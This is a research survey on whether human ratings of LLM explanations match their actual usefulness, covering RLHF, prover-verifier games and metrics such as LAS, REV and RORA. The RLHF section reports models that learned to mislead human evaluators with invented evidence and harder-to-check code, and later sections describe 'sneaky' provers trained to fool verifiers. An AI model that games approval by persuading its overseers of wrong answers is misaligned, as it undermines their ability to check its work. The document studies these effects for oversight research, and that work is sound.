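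### When ratings and performance agree

*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) reports that people preferred structured formats but did better with plain step-by-step reasoning. In the study, 50 people looked for planted errors in GPT-5's reasoning, presented in six formats. The favourite format, which states a plan and then carries it out, got 13 votes and plain reasoning got 11, a difference too small to show a preference. The difference in performance is more convincing. People located 95.5% of the errors in plain reasoning and 57.1% in the planned format, although each figure comes from only about two dozen judgments.

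People also gave plain reasoning the highest average scores for how easy it was to understand and how far they would rely on it. So the format rated highest on both measures was also the one that worked best, unlike the winner of the overall vote.

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found even closer agreement on logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. They gave 80 people answers from ChatGPT-5 and chose the questions so that 60% of the answers were right.

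| Shown with the answer | People's accuracy (%) | Wrong AI answers corrected (%) | Rated clarity (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48.5 | 27.5 | |
| ChatGPT-5's explanation | 72.5 | 47.5 | 4.40 |
| Expert's explanation | 55.5 | 36.2 | 3.70 |
| Probability of each choice | 47.0 | 35.0 | 3.74 |

The model's explanations got the highest ratings and led to the highest accuracy by a wide margin. They also helped people correct the model's mistakes, which would have been harder if the explanations were merely persuasive. The 24-point gain in accuracy is too large to dismiss, even though each group had only 20 people.

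The same researchers found no such benefit with visual puzzles, in which people worked out the missing panel of a pattern. In a separate experiment, 27 people solved these puzzles in stages. Seeing the AI's answer raised their accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%. Seeing an explanation as well raised their confidence but not their accuracy, which was 48.8%.

One likely reason for the difference is that an LSAT question is a short text, so people can check each step of an explanation against it. Checking a verbal description of a visual pattern is harder. Lim and colleagues cite Fok and Weld's argument that explanations help only when people can use them to verify the answer. Palod and colleagues chose people who couldn't solve the problems themselves, which may be why no explanation in their experiment raised accuracy by more than about seven points.

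## Training a model for approval or readability

Developers also use ratings to train models, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's outputs, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict the ratings. Developers then train the first model to write text that the reward model scores highly. Ratings that identify good text fairly well can stop doing so once a model is trained to raise them.

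### Why hard selection widens the gap

Suppose 70% of a generator's rationales are sound and get a rating of 7 out of 10, 29% contain an obvious mistake and get a 3, and 1% are wrong but very persuasive and get a 9 (these numbers are invented). Ratings are a good guide to soundness here, since nearly all the rationales rated 7 or more are sound. Now suppose the generator writes several rationales for each question and keeps the highest-rated one.

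| Rationales to choose from | Average rating of the one kept | Sound (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.9 | 70 |
| 10 | 7.2 | 90 |
| 100 | 8.3 | 37 |
| 1,000 | 9.0 | 0 |

Picking the highest-rated of 10 rationales filters out obvious mistakes. When there are 100 to pick from, the extra choice mostly turns up rare rationales with persuasive mistakes, so the rating keeps rising while the rationales get worse. Training has a similar effect because it makes highly rated kinds of text more probable and can continue for thousands of steps.

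The collapse happens only if raters prefer some wrong text to sound text. If their errors were random, selecting more strongly for high ratings would usually still improve the rationales, but by less than the ratings would indicate. Both cases are examples of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people make it a target.

### A test with human evaluators

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect in two tasks in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In QuALITY, a model answers a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. In APPS, it writes a Python program, which counts as correct only if it passes every test in the dataset.

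The researchers trained models with seven billion parameters. For QuALITY, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots' replies. For APPS, they rewarded passing the two easiest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had also relied on a few simple tests.

Paid evaluators then judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which were which. They had three minutes for each QuALITY answer, with the passage in front of them, and ten minutes for each program.

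| Task and reward | Change in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate (%) | Wrong outputs accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, judgments of arguments | +6.0 | 42.9 → 58.5 | 41.0 → 65.1 |
| QuALITY, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 | 40.8 → 48.2 | 46.7 → 70.2 |
| APPS, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3 → 45.7 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

The outputs hardly became more correct in any of the three cases. In the first, evaluators ended up less accurate than chance, which acceptance bias can't fully explain. If about half the answers were right throughout, the figures imply that evaluators also accepted roughly ten percentage points fewer of the right answers, so they got worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

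Training for approval also did not necessarily make a model's output easier to read. On QuALITY, the trained model made more consistent arguments for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. The model trained on APPS wrote programs that were harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators had to rely on their own simple tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but 26.8% of the dataset's tests, compared with 58.3% for the original model's program.

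### Missing text

The QuALITY results look much weaker as evidence about ordinary RLHF after Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code. They found that the training had cut each story to 482 tokens, which by GPT-4o's estimate made 86–88% of the questions impossible to answer. The reward models did not receive the story. The model therefore couldn't learn to answer correctly, and the reward models could score arguments only on how plausible they sounded. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, the model chose the same answer letter for about 98% of the questions.

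They then repaired the setup with the Chatbot Arena reward. They gave both models the full story, switched to a newer model that could read it, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original setup.

When Chandna and colleagues cut the stories short again and kept their other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text explains why the model failed to improve, but the fall in accuracy must also have depended on the choice of model or the prompting. They did not repeat the human evaluation, so nobody knows whether people would find the repaired model's remaining mistakes more convincing. They also did not revisit the APPS experiment, although its training cut off about a third of the programming problems and limited the programs to 384 tokens, which may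 have encouraged dense code.

Wen's group replied that limited information is part of a realistic setup, since human judges in earlier work hadn't read the whole story either. Chandna and colleagues point out that those judges had other aids. The human measurements are still valid, because people did accept more of the trained models' wrong answers. These measurements show what can happen when a model trains against a judge that can't check its claims, but not that this is normal when the judge can check.

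### Training for correct answers alone

A developer who has the right answers can reward a model for correct answers instead of for approval. Persuasive mistakes then get no reward, but the text may become unreadable. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from the GPT-4 family this way on grade-school mathematics. The model began solving each problem several times within a single solution, and later wrote largely unintelligible text that still ended in the right answer. Contractors who had 45 seconds per solution became slower and less accurate at judging whether it was correct.

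DeepSeek had a similar problem with R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1 that mixed languages in its traces. For R1, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language and reported that this slightly reduced performance.

### The prover-verifier game

Kirchner and colleagues wanted solutions that a weaker reader can check. Formally, that requires two properties. Completeness means that the solutions are correct and the reader accepts them, and soundness means that no similar model can get the reader to accept a wrong solution. Real models can only approximate this. The training uses a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier, and repeats these steps:

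1. The verifier learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using examples whose answers the researchers know.
2. The prover receives new problems and a randomly assigned role, "helpful" or "sneaky". The helpful prover should write correct solutions that convince the verifier, and the sneaky prover should write incorrect ones that convince it.
3. The researchers add the prover's solutions to the examples and train a new verifier, which has to cope with the latest tricks.

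The reward depends on V′, the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score for the prover's solutions to the same problem in the same role.

| | Solution fits the role | Solution doesn't fit the role |
|---|---|---|
| V′ above 0 | +V′ | −V′ |
| V′ at or below 0 | −1 | −1 |

A correct solution that scores 0.8 above average gives the helpful prover a reward of 0.8 and the sneaky prover a reward of −0.8. An unconvincing solution gives either prover −1, whether or not it is correct. This scheme puts being convincing ahead of being correct, and the researchers got worse results when they reversed the order. They suspect that the two roles then developed different styles, so the verifier could recognise the sneaky prover without finding its mistakes.

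Over successive rounds, the helpful prover solved more problems, and contractors judged its solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, its solutions were as easy to judge as those of the model before training, and many more of them were right. The main human study collected 15,983 judgments from 75 contractors. The evidence that people also found the sneaky solutions harder to judge in later rounds is weaker, because it comes from a pilot in which 10 people saw the rounds in order over a month and may have got tired or learned from practice.

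Kirchner and colleagues also trained provers only to convince the verifier, which is closer to RLHF. They stopped each round when fewer than 20% of the prover's solutions were correct, which happened with many of the verifiers. Retraining the verifier usually made it harder to fool, but the pilot study showed no significant improvement in people's ability to judge the solutions.

The verifier's size also matters. The game worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's training compute. When the verifier was ten times smaller than that range, the prover wrote rambling nonsense. When it was as large as the prover, the prover's solutions were accurate but hard to read. A developer who wants text that people can check would have to find a verifier whose weaknesses resemble people's.

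### The legibility tax

The helpful prover was still less accurate than the prover trained only for correctness. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the difference at about 20 percentage points (60% against 80%). Kirchner and colleagues call this loss the legibility tax. They suspect their experiment overstates it, because the prover had to work out the answer and present it in the same text. They suggest that one model could solve the problem and another could turn its working into a readable solution.

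Kim and Lee first trained a solver to give correct answers. They then trained a second model, the translator, to rewrite the solver's solutions in a way that convinced a small verifier without changing the answer. They also trained a sneaky version of the translator to write convincing arguments for wrong answers, and trained the verifier on the output of both versions.

| System | Correct answers (%) |
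|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6 |
| Solver alone | 57.0 |
| Solver and translator | 56.9 |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3 |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so it lost almost no accuracy. Keeping the answer is easier than making the solution readable, since the translator only has to copy it. Kim and Lee did no human study. Their evidence of readability is that the verifier became harder to fool in the second round and that the translated solutions looked shorter and better structured.

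People would need to test the translations of wrong answers in particular. The solver is wrong on 43% of the problems, and the translator must present those wrong answers in orderly steps. A translation is useful if it exposes the mistake, but if it hides the mistake, readers could be worse off than with the solver's messy original. Kim and Lee call a translation "faithful" if it has the same answer as the original, even if it doesn't describe how the solver got there.

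The 22.3% figure also overstates the advantage over an ordinary game. In Kim and Lee's version, the prover couldn't reason before writing its proof, which they acknowledge may be a main cause of its low score. The solver and translator were both versions of Llama 2, a 2023 model, so a stronger model might lose less accuracy in either system.

### Rewarding help with related questions

A developer can also reward a rationale for helping a reader. Joshi and colleagues did this after finding that useful rationales also help people answer related questions. Asking people about every rationale during training would have been too expensive, so they used language models as readers.

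Their score, GEN-U, works on a set of related questions for each original one. If the original asks whether the Moscow Kremlin would fit inside Disneyland, a related question might ask whether the Kremlin is the bigger of the two. A rationale that gives both areas helps with either question, while one that only leaks the answer "yes" could mislead a reader on the related question, where the answer is "no". For each related question, the score is:

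- −1 if the reader is wrong with the rationale
- 1 if the reader is wrong without the rationale and right with it
- 0 if the reader is right both times

GEN-U is the most common of these values across the related questions. Joshi and colleagues used it to train T5-Large, whose rationales had helped people least, and then repeated their human study.

| | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Useful rationales | 15.1 | 17.0 |
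| Not useful | 44.1 | 40.2 |
| Unsure | 40.8 | 42.8 |
| Model's own accuracy | 67.0 | 65.1 |

The share of useful rationales rose by 2 points and the share that were not useful fell by 4, while the model's accuracy fell by 2 points. With 458 test questions, chance could explain each of these changes. GPT-3's rationales remained well ahead without this training.

The GEN-U score is probably the weak point. It predicts a rationale's usefulness to people better than the model's accuracy does, but its Theil's U is only 0.227, so it removes less than a quarter of the uncertainty about usefulness. Training hard on it would run into Goodhart's law again.

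### Rewarding traces that other models can finish

*Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents REMUL, a method that rewards a model when other models can continue its reasoning to the same answer. REMUL cuts the reasoning trace of the first model, the speaker, after 25%, 50% and 75% of its lines. Three other language models, the listeners, continue from each cut and give an answer. The speaker earns a point for each of the nine answers that matches its own. A separate round of training then teaches the speaker to give correct answers, adjusting a small set of added parameters and ignoring the text of the trace.

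The table shows averages over four reasoning tests for one speaker, Qwen3-14B. To measure faithfulness, the researchers suggested an answer in the prompt and looked at cases where the speaker changed its answer. The middle column gives the share of those cases in which the speaker cited the suggestion as the reason.

| Training | Accuracy (%) | Cites the hint (%) | Legibility score |
|---|---|---|---|
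| None | 51.3 | 65.9 | 93.2 |
| Listener reward only | 48.1 | 69.9 | 94.7 |
| Correctness only | 54.0 | 63.6 | 91.1 |
| Both in one reward | 49.8 | 63.7 | 93.2 |
| REMUL | 53.0 | 68.4 | 94.1 |

Combining both goals in one reward failed because the model made almost no progress on correctness. Training for each separately worked better, and REMUL was only one point less accurate than training for correctness alone. The gains are small, though, and two of the four tests have no more than 202 questions. The clearest improvement in accuracy, from 32.6% to 35.7%, is on a set of 3,259 logic puzzles.

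The legibility scores come from an LLM judge, so they don't show that people found the traces easier to follow. They also started above 90 and changed by about a point. The model did use fewer phrases such as "Wait" and "Hold on" on all four tests, which suggests that the traces became tidier.

REMUL rewards agreement rather than usefulness, so a trace that leads every listener to the speaker's wrong answer receives the full reward. The training also made the speaker's answers depend more on its trace. This made the reasoning more faithful, but it also meant that errors the researchers inserted into the trace did more damage.

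### Which traces weaker models can use

Developers who train only for accuracy might be losing this kind of usefulness without noticing. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, collected 84,396 traces from 12 open models on mathematics, science and law-school admission questions. They had two small models finish each problem from longer and longer portions of the trace. A trace's "transfer utility" is the small models' average accuracy across all the portions. The researchers used only problems that all the large models had solved, so the large models' wrong answers don't affect the comparison.

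GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12 models, at 81%, but ranked eleventh for transfer utility. OpenReasoning-32B was only 58% accurate but ranked second. Roytburg and colleagues report a correlation of −0.39 between accuracy and transfer utility, but their conclusion that the best models write the least useful traces is too strong. Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 tied for third in accuracy and ranked first and third for transfer utility. The overall rankings of the 12 models give a correlation of only about −0.17, which is hardly distinguishable from zero with so few models.

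Length correlated more strongly with transfer utility (0.68). Long traces presumably spell out steps that a small model can't fill in. They can also reveal the answer, but the rankings stayed much the same when the researchers counted only the text before the answer first appeared. Small models may therefore benefit from the kind of long, repetitive trace that tired people in the study by Bhambri and colleagues.

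Reward models, a stand-in for human ratings, were poor predictors of how useful the same traces were. Roytburg and colleagues scored the traces with two reward models trained on preferences and a third that scores individual steps. For individual traces, the correlations with transfer utility ranged from −0.09 to 0.02. All these traces had reached the right answer, so the result doesn't mean that reward models can't recognise good reasoning. But using them to choose among correct traces would help weaker readers no more than picking at random.

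Transfer utility also differs from ease of checking. On mathematics, small models were better at spotting wrong solutions when the traces came from generators with high transfer utility. On graduate-level science, this link disappeared once the researchers controlled for length, probably because a small model can't check facts it hasn't learned.

### Low cost, little testing on people

Accuracy falls most when one text or one reward has to serve both goals, as in the original prover-verifier game and the combined reward that Sivakumaran's group tried. Separating the goals reduced the loss to about a point or less, but neither the translator nor REMUL has been tested with human readers. The prover-verifier game has been, but it lost 20 points of accuracy. It made people better at judging solutions specifically to easy mathematics problems, in a setting where the developers already had the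 answers for training.

None of these methods has been shown to make people's preferences match what is useful, since the researchers didn't test whether people came to prefer the texts that were more helpful to them or to a reader model. The translator is the simplest to test next. Researchers could show people the solver's original solutions and the translations, including those with wrong answers, ask which they prefer, and measure how accurately they judge each kind within Kirchner's 45-second limit.

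## How an evaluation can hide the gap, and a design that shows it

Few researchers have measured both preference and usefulness on the same rationales, and many common designs would hide even a large gap. Researchers had good reasons for several of these design choices, and fixing one problem can create another.

### Showing raters the answer

Raters who know the correct answer judge whether a rationale fits it. A reader model isn't given the answer, so the rationale has to support the right choice more than the others. Some CommonsenseQA questions have more than one defensible answer, so Wiegreffe and colleagues showed raters the correct answer and hid the other choices to keep disagreement with the label out of the ratings. But raters who can't see the other choices won't notice when a rationale also fits one of them. For example, "Eating a hamburger with friends is enjoyable" supports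 "have fun", but it supports "tasty" about as well.

Having raters answer the question first doesn't help reveal the gap if the researchers then discard everyone who got it wrong, because the remaining raters could find the answer without the explanation. *e-ViL* (2021), a benchmark for explanations of answers about images, follows this procedure to make sure that raters have thought about the question.

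A better test would use two groups of raters, one that sees the label and one that doesn't, and keep everyone's ratings. The difference between the two groups' ratings would show how much people's approval depends on knowing the answer.

### Rating only the items a model got right

The same benchmark includes ratings only for questions the model answered correctly, 300 for each model and dataset. The simplifying assumption is that an explanation for a wrong answer is always false. Marasović, Beltagy and colleagues (2021) followed this practice in *Few-Shot Self-Rationalization with Natural Language Prompts*, with 360 correctly answered items per model.

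Rating only rationales for correct answers also avoids disagreement over the label, but it removes every fluent argument for a wrong answer, and those are the rationales most likely to mislead a reader. Wiegreffe and colleagues warn that it may make explanations look better than they are.

The overall score in *e-ViL* multiplies the model's accuracy by the average rating of its explanations for correct answers, so every explanation of a wrong answer effectively gets a zero. Suppose two generators each answer 70% of the questions correctly and earn an average rating of 0.8 on those. For wrong answers, one writes gibberish and the other writes persuasive arguments. Readers will do worse with the second, but both generators score 0.56.

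Rating rationales for wrong answers as well as right ones can also produce evidence against a gap. In *ZARA* (2023), rationales that people found plausible came with correct answers much more often than implausible ones did, so ratings would have helped a reader decide which rationales to follow. But its benchmark includes tasks such as picking the more nonsensical of two sentences, which people can do without help, so they can easily reject an argument for the wrong sentence. The result may not hold for questions that raters can't answer themselves.

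### Leaving out the no-rationale baseline

A reader given a rationale can score well even if the rationale didn't help. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had language models predict the outputs of small text classifiers, with and without explanations of how the classifiers worked. One classifier sorted biographies into dentists, physicians and surgeons. One explanation method linked "dentist" to words such as "Dentistry" and "teeth", while another linked it to "Scholarship" and "Professor", which counted against that class. The language models' average score was 0.712 with either method.

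The readers could see the profession names and probably just classified the biographies themselves. On several datasets, they scored above 0.7 with only a task description and the class names. Explanations usually raised the score a little, and raised it most where the classes were hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance.

Chan, Nie and colleagues (2022), in *FRAME*, attribute the unreliability of earlier measures to the same kind of prior knowledge. They instead use a reader with no pretraining, which has to rely on the text it gets. This isolates the rationale's contribution, but such a reader is unlike any model that people use. Subtracting each reader's own baseline is simpler and keeps the result relevant to real models.

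Explanations can be scored against more than one baseline. *Are Human Explanations Always Helpful?* (2023) proposes a score that adds two differences in accuracy. The first is the accuracy of a reader trained and tested with explanations minus that of a reader trained and tested without them. The second uses a reader trained without explanations, and is its accuracy when it receives them in the test minus its accuracy when it doesn't. A gain of 10 points on the first and a loss of 8 on the second would sum to a gain of 2, so researchers should report the two separately.

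### Testing with gold rationales

Gold rationales are convenient to test because datasets already contain them. But the people who wrote them knew the answers, so a test that uses only gold rationales can't show whether a model's own rationales help. In the T5 experiments described earlier, such a test would have missed the harm that generated rationales caused.

Researchers also use gold rationales as a standard for quality. Marasović and colleagues had raters judge the gold rationale alongside the generated one, partly to give the raters a reference point. This may encourage raters to favor rationales that resemble the gold text. Automatic scores such as BLEU, which counts shared phrases, measure that resemblance directly. Hase and colleagues found no correlation between BLEU and their measure of how much an explanation helps a reader.

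Gold rationales are also not always the best available. Chen and colleagues scored CoS-E rationales for new information, and those that a model wrote for the correct answers averaged 0.41, while the human-written ones averaged 0.24.

### Rationales that give away the answer

Leakage can make ratings and usefulness appear to agree, because raters and reader models both respond to it. Hase and colleagues collected ratings of explanations for 200 items each from CoS-E and e-SNLI. The best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation leaked, meaning that a reader model could get the answer from the explanation alone. Explanations that turned a wrong prediction into a right one scored no higher than explanations that changed nothing. Among leaking explanations on CoS-E, for example, the two groups averaged 2.58 and 2.65 out of 5, respectively.

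Their measure, leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS), corrects for this by averaging leaking and non-leaking explanations separately. Each item receives a gain:

gain = (1 if the reader is right with question and explanation, otherwise 0) − (1 if it is right with the question alone, otherwise 0)

LAS = ½ × (average gain for leaking explanations + average gain for non-leaking explanations)

"Right" here means matching the generator's answer. To study accuracy change, researchers can substitute the correct answer. This invented example has 100 questions:

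| | Leaking | Not leaking |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 80 | 20 |
| Right with the question alone | 48 | 12 |
| Right with the explanation too | 76 | 9 |
| Average gain | +0.35 | −0.15 |

The uncorrected gain is 25 points, from 60 right answers to 85. LAS is ½ × (0.35 − 0.15) = 0.10, or 10 points. LAS is lower because it reflects the harm done by the explanations that didn't leak, which the uncorrected gain hid.

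The correction is only partial, because leaking explanations still supply half of the score. It also depends on a model's yes-or-no judgment of whether each explanation leaks. When three of the researchers checked 600 items by hand, they found leakage in 87 of the 214 explanations that the model had classed as non-leaking. The smaller group can also have very few items. In e-SNLI, 97% of human explanations leak, so a test of 250 would have about eight non-leaking items, which would determine half of the score.

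REV, by Chen and colleagues, takes a different approach. It compares the rationale with a sentence that merely combines the question and the answer, such as "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." Two trained readers estimate the probability of the answer, one from this restatement alone and the other from the restatement and the rationale:

REV = log P(answer, given rationale + restatement) − log P(answer, given restatement)

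If the rationale raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.9, REV is about 0.59 with natural logarithms. A rationale that only repeats the restatement should score about 0. On ECQA, such restatements scored low on REV but high on LAS. REV also ranked four sources of rationales in the same order as human raters, who judged 230 examples.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that REV can give a high score to a rationale for a wrong answer, and that it does not measure whether the rationale is true. In *RORA*, Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) found that REV also has trouble with the yes/no questions of StrategyQA, where a restatement such as "Chuck Norris could ride a horse" already reveals the answer and leaves little for a rationale to add. Their measure, RORA, uses a small model to find the words that give away the answer. A second model rewrites those words to suit each possible answer, and the reader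 model trains on all the versions and learns to ignore the words that vary.

| Text | LAS | REV | RORA | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written facts | 0.024 | −0.038 | 0.115 | |
| The same facts plus the answer | undefined | 0.145 | 0.119 | |
| Question and answer restated | 0.131 | −0.005 | 0.043 | |
| The answer alone | undefined | 0.147 | 0.038 | |
| GPT-4's rationales | 0.161 | −0.066 | 0.283 | 2.69 |
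| GPT-3.5's rationales | 0.215 | −0.083 | 0.253 | 2.32 |
| Llama 2's rationales | 0.084 | −0.035 | 0.100 | 1.16 |
| Flan-T5's rationales | 0.027 | −0.013 | 0.061 | 0.39 |

REV is highest for the bare answer. LAS is higher for the restatement than for the human-written facts, and it can't be computed when every text leaks the answer, because the non-leaking group is empty. RORA handles these cases better, although its creators chose the test. RORA may also discount sound reasons that reveal the answer, as many in e-SNLI do.

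REV and RORA both cite agreement with human raters as evidence that their measures work. That makes sense if the aim is to replace raters, but researchers who choose a measure because it agrees with ratings can't use it to test whether ratings match usefulness.

Attempts to remove prior knowledge can bring leakage back. Some researchers replace class names such as "surgeon" with labels such as "Class_1", so that readers have to learn the classes from the explanations. Poché and colleagues tested this setup with a deliberately worthless explanation that just names the class behind each label, and it beat all the real explanation methods they tested. They recommend including an explanation like this in any test that hides the class names.

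### Choosing a metric that moves the other way

In Kunz and colleagues' ECQA results, macro-F1 rose while accuracy fell, which shows that the choice of metric can reverse a conclusion. Accuracy can also mislead if the reader is allowed to decline to answer. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), GPT-3.5 had to predict how a model would answer an altered question, before and after seeing the model's explanation of its original answer.

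| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Made a guess (%) | 50.5 | 90.1 |
| Right, out of all questions (%) | 36.8 | 62.4 |
| Right, out of the guesses made (%) | 72.9 | 69.3 |

Accuracy rose by nearly 26 points only because the reader guessed more often. Its guesses were right slightly less often than before. If its earlier guesses stayed the same, about 65% of the additional guesses were right, so the explanations may have contained some information. Forcing the reader to guess in both conditions would show how much information they contained.

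Measures based on probability, such as REV and RORA, can rise even when no answer changes. If the probability of the correct choice goes from 0.20 to 0.35 while a wrong choice stays at 0.40, the score improves but the reader still gets the question wrong.

### Asking for a verdict

Many researchers ask people whether an explanation helps but don't measure whether it does. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, 12 people ranked 120 explanations of 40 fact-checking claims on several criteria, including "helpfulness", defined as giving information that helps readers check the claim. Such rankings are easy to collect, but they don't measure whether a reader would judge the claim correctly. In the meal experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, most people found the ingredient list more helpful but caught more of the AI's mistakes with the photographs.

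Using an LLM judge instead of people costs even less. But developers train many language models on human preferences, so a judge may favour the same qualities as the raters. In the film study, for example, both people and LLM judges gave longer explanations higher scores. Agreement between the two is then weak evidence that either can recognise a useful explanation.

*Explanation-Guided Distillation for Human-Aligned LLM-Judges* (Ghari, Peters and colleagues, Apple, November 2026) illustrates current practice. The researchers trained small models to predict the scores people give to summaries, chatbot conversations and books. One model writes comments on the item, and another reads them and predicts the score. The researchers initially trained the first model to imitate a larger teacher model's comments, then rewarded it for comments that made the second model's predictions more accurate.

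To assess whether the comments would also be useful to a human reader, they had another language model accept or reject each one. It was supposed to accept comments that cited relevant evidence, connected it to the task, and were substantive and specific. The first three columns of numbers show how well the predictions correlated with people's scores:

| Task | No comments | Imitated comments | Rewarded comments | Imitated comments accepted (%) | Rewarded comments accepted (%) |
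|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 0.246 | 0.464 | 0.480 | 97.7 | 98.2 |
| Chatbot safety | 0.672 | 0.665 | 0.709 | 83.7 | 84.6 |
| Book recommendations | 0.286 | 0.251 | 0.346 | 99.9 | 99.9 |

For books, the rewarded comments led to clearly better predictions than the imitated ones, but the judge accepted 99.9% of both. On two of the three tasks, predictions made with the imitated comments were also worse than those made without comments, which would be the below-baseline form of the gap. However, these differences are small, and the comparison is rough because the model without comments was trained differently.

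When Ghari and colleagues replaced some of the comments with generic ones, the judge's acceptance rate fell to 68.0%, 33.8% and 84.6% on the three tasks. The judge could often detect empty text, but its verdicts barely indicated which of two reasonable sets of comments helped more. Ghari and colleagues' own results included a better measure of how useful the comments were to a model, and a similar test with people would have shown whether the comments helped people too.

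### Comparing averages

Average ratings can agree with average task performance across generators even when ratings don't predict which of one generator's rationales are more useful. Suppose one generator writes mostly sound rationales and another writes mostly nonsense. People will prefer the first generator's rationales and do better on the task with them. But the ones they like best may be no more useful than the rest. A developer who wants to use ratings to pick the best of several rationales needs to know whether ratings predict usefulness among rationales from the same generator.

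Rankings of a few systems are also weak evidence. With four systems, a measure unrelated to human ratings would still put them in the same order 1 time in 24. (Jiang and colleagues also compared scores for individual rationales, which is more convincing.)

Averages also depend on how many of each type of item the test contains. In the electricity study by Lukassen and colleagues, explanations raised readers' accuracy on normal forecasts and lowered it on abnormal ones. If a share *p* of the forecasts is abnormal, overall accuracy is:

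without explanations: 0.950 × (1 − *p*) + 0.30 × *p*

with explanations: 0.983 × (1 − *p*) + 0.15 × *p*

| Abnormal forecasts in the test (%) | Accuracy without explanations (%) | Accuracy with explanations (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.4 | 97.5 |
| 5 | 91.8 | 94.1 |
| 18 | 83.3 | 83.3 |
| 50 | 62.5 | 56.7 |

When 5% of forecasts are abnormal, explanations seem to help by more than two points overall, even though they halve the detection of abnormal inputs. At about 18%, the 3.3-point gain on normal forecasts and the 15-point loss on abnormal ones cancel out, and above that share explanations hurt overall.

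A higher average also doesn't necessarily mean that the explanations are worth having. Among 1,000 forecasts, 5% of them abnormal, explanations would prevent about 31 false alarms but cause readers to miss 7 or 8 more abnormal forecasts. They would do more harm than good if missing an abnormal forecast is more than about four times as bad as a false alarm.

The loss on abnormal forecasts was statistically significant, but the gain on normal ones was not (p = 0.08). If the true gain on normal forecasts were zero and 5% of forecasts were abnormal, accuracy would be 91.0% with explanations, slightly below the 91.8% without them. Reporting accuracy separately for the two types avoids the problem and lets readers calculate the average for the mix they expect.

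### A design that measures both

A study that could find either form of the gap would run as follows:

1. **Choose the questions.** Pick ones that readers answer correctly about half to three quarters of the time without help, so that rationales have room to help and to harm. Include many questions that the generator gets wrong.
2. **Collect the rationales.** Have the generator write two for each question without seeing the answer. Add a gold rationale, a placebo from a different question, and a sentence that only states the generator's answer.
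3. **Collect the ratings.** Show people the question, all the choices and the two generated rationales, but not the correct answer, and ask which rationale is better. Have a second group do the same with the answer visible.
4. **Measure usefulness on the same items.** Have several reader models answer every question with no rationale and then, in separate runs, with each of the texts. Have a third group of people answer before and after reading one of the generated rationales.
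5. **Split the results.** Analyse rationales that argue for the correct answer separately from those that argue for a wrong one, and count the answers that changed in each direction.

Each comparison then answers a different question:

| Comparison | What a difference would show |
|---|---|
| Preferred − rejected | Whether ratings identify the more useful text |
| Preferred − no rationale | Whether the text people like helps or hurts |
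| Generated − placebo | Whether the content matters or just the presence of text |
| Generated − bare answer | Whether the reasons add anything to the answer |
| Gold − generated | How much a better rationale could help |

A placebo rationale taken from another e-SNLI pair can still signal a label through its template, so researchers should draw placebos equally from all three labels.

The readers should differ in strength and come from different developers. In the study by Poché and colleagues, three of the four readers agreed with each other on about 85% of their predictions, so adding similar models provides little new evidence. The fourth, Llama-3.1-8B, reversed the pattern of small gains. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) reports that its main conclusions held with both GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-R1 as readers, but leaves open how closely such readers match people. Hase and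 colleagues found that people were better at predicting human answers and models were better at predicting model answers, by about 13 points on average, so models can't simply replace the human readers in step 4.

Noisy ratings also make any relationship between ratings and usefulness look weaker than it is. With the reliability of 0.56 calculated earlier for three typical raters, a true correlation of 0.40 would appear as about 0.30. Researchers should estimate this effect before concluding that ratings are uninformative.

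### How many items it takes

Most rationales don't change a reader's answer, so a test needs many items to detect a small effect. Suppose a rationale changes 10% of the answers, turning 6% from wrong to right and 4% from right to wrong. The net gain is two points. For a comparison in which the same items appear in both conditions, the approximate number needed is:

*n* = 7.85 × (*c* − *d*²) / *d*²

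Here *c* is the share of answers that change and *d* is the net change. The constant 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level. With *c* = 0.10 and *d* = 0.02, *n* is about 1,950 items.

Hase and colleagues had people rate explanations for 200 items per dataset, Chen and colleagues used 230, and Wiegreffe and colleagues used 250. With 250 items, a study would have only about a 17% chance of detecting the two-point change, and it could reliably detect only changes of about 5.6 points or more. Researchers can run reader models on thousands of further questions, but without ratings for those questions, the results can't show whether people preferred the more useful rationale.

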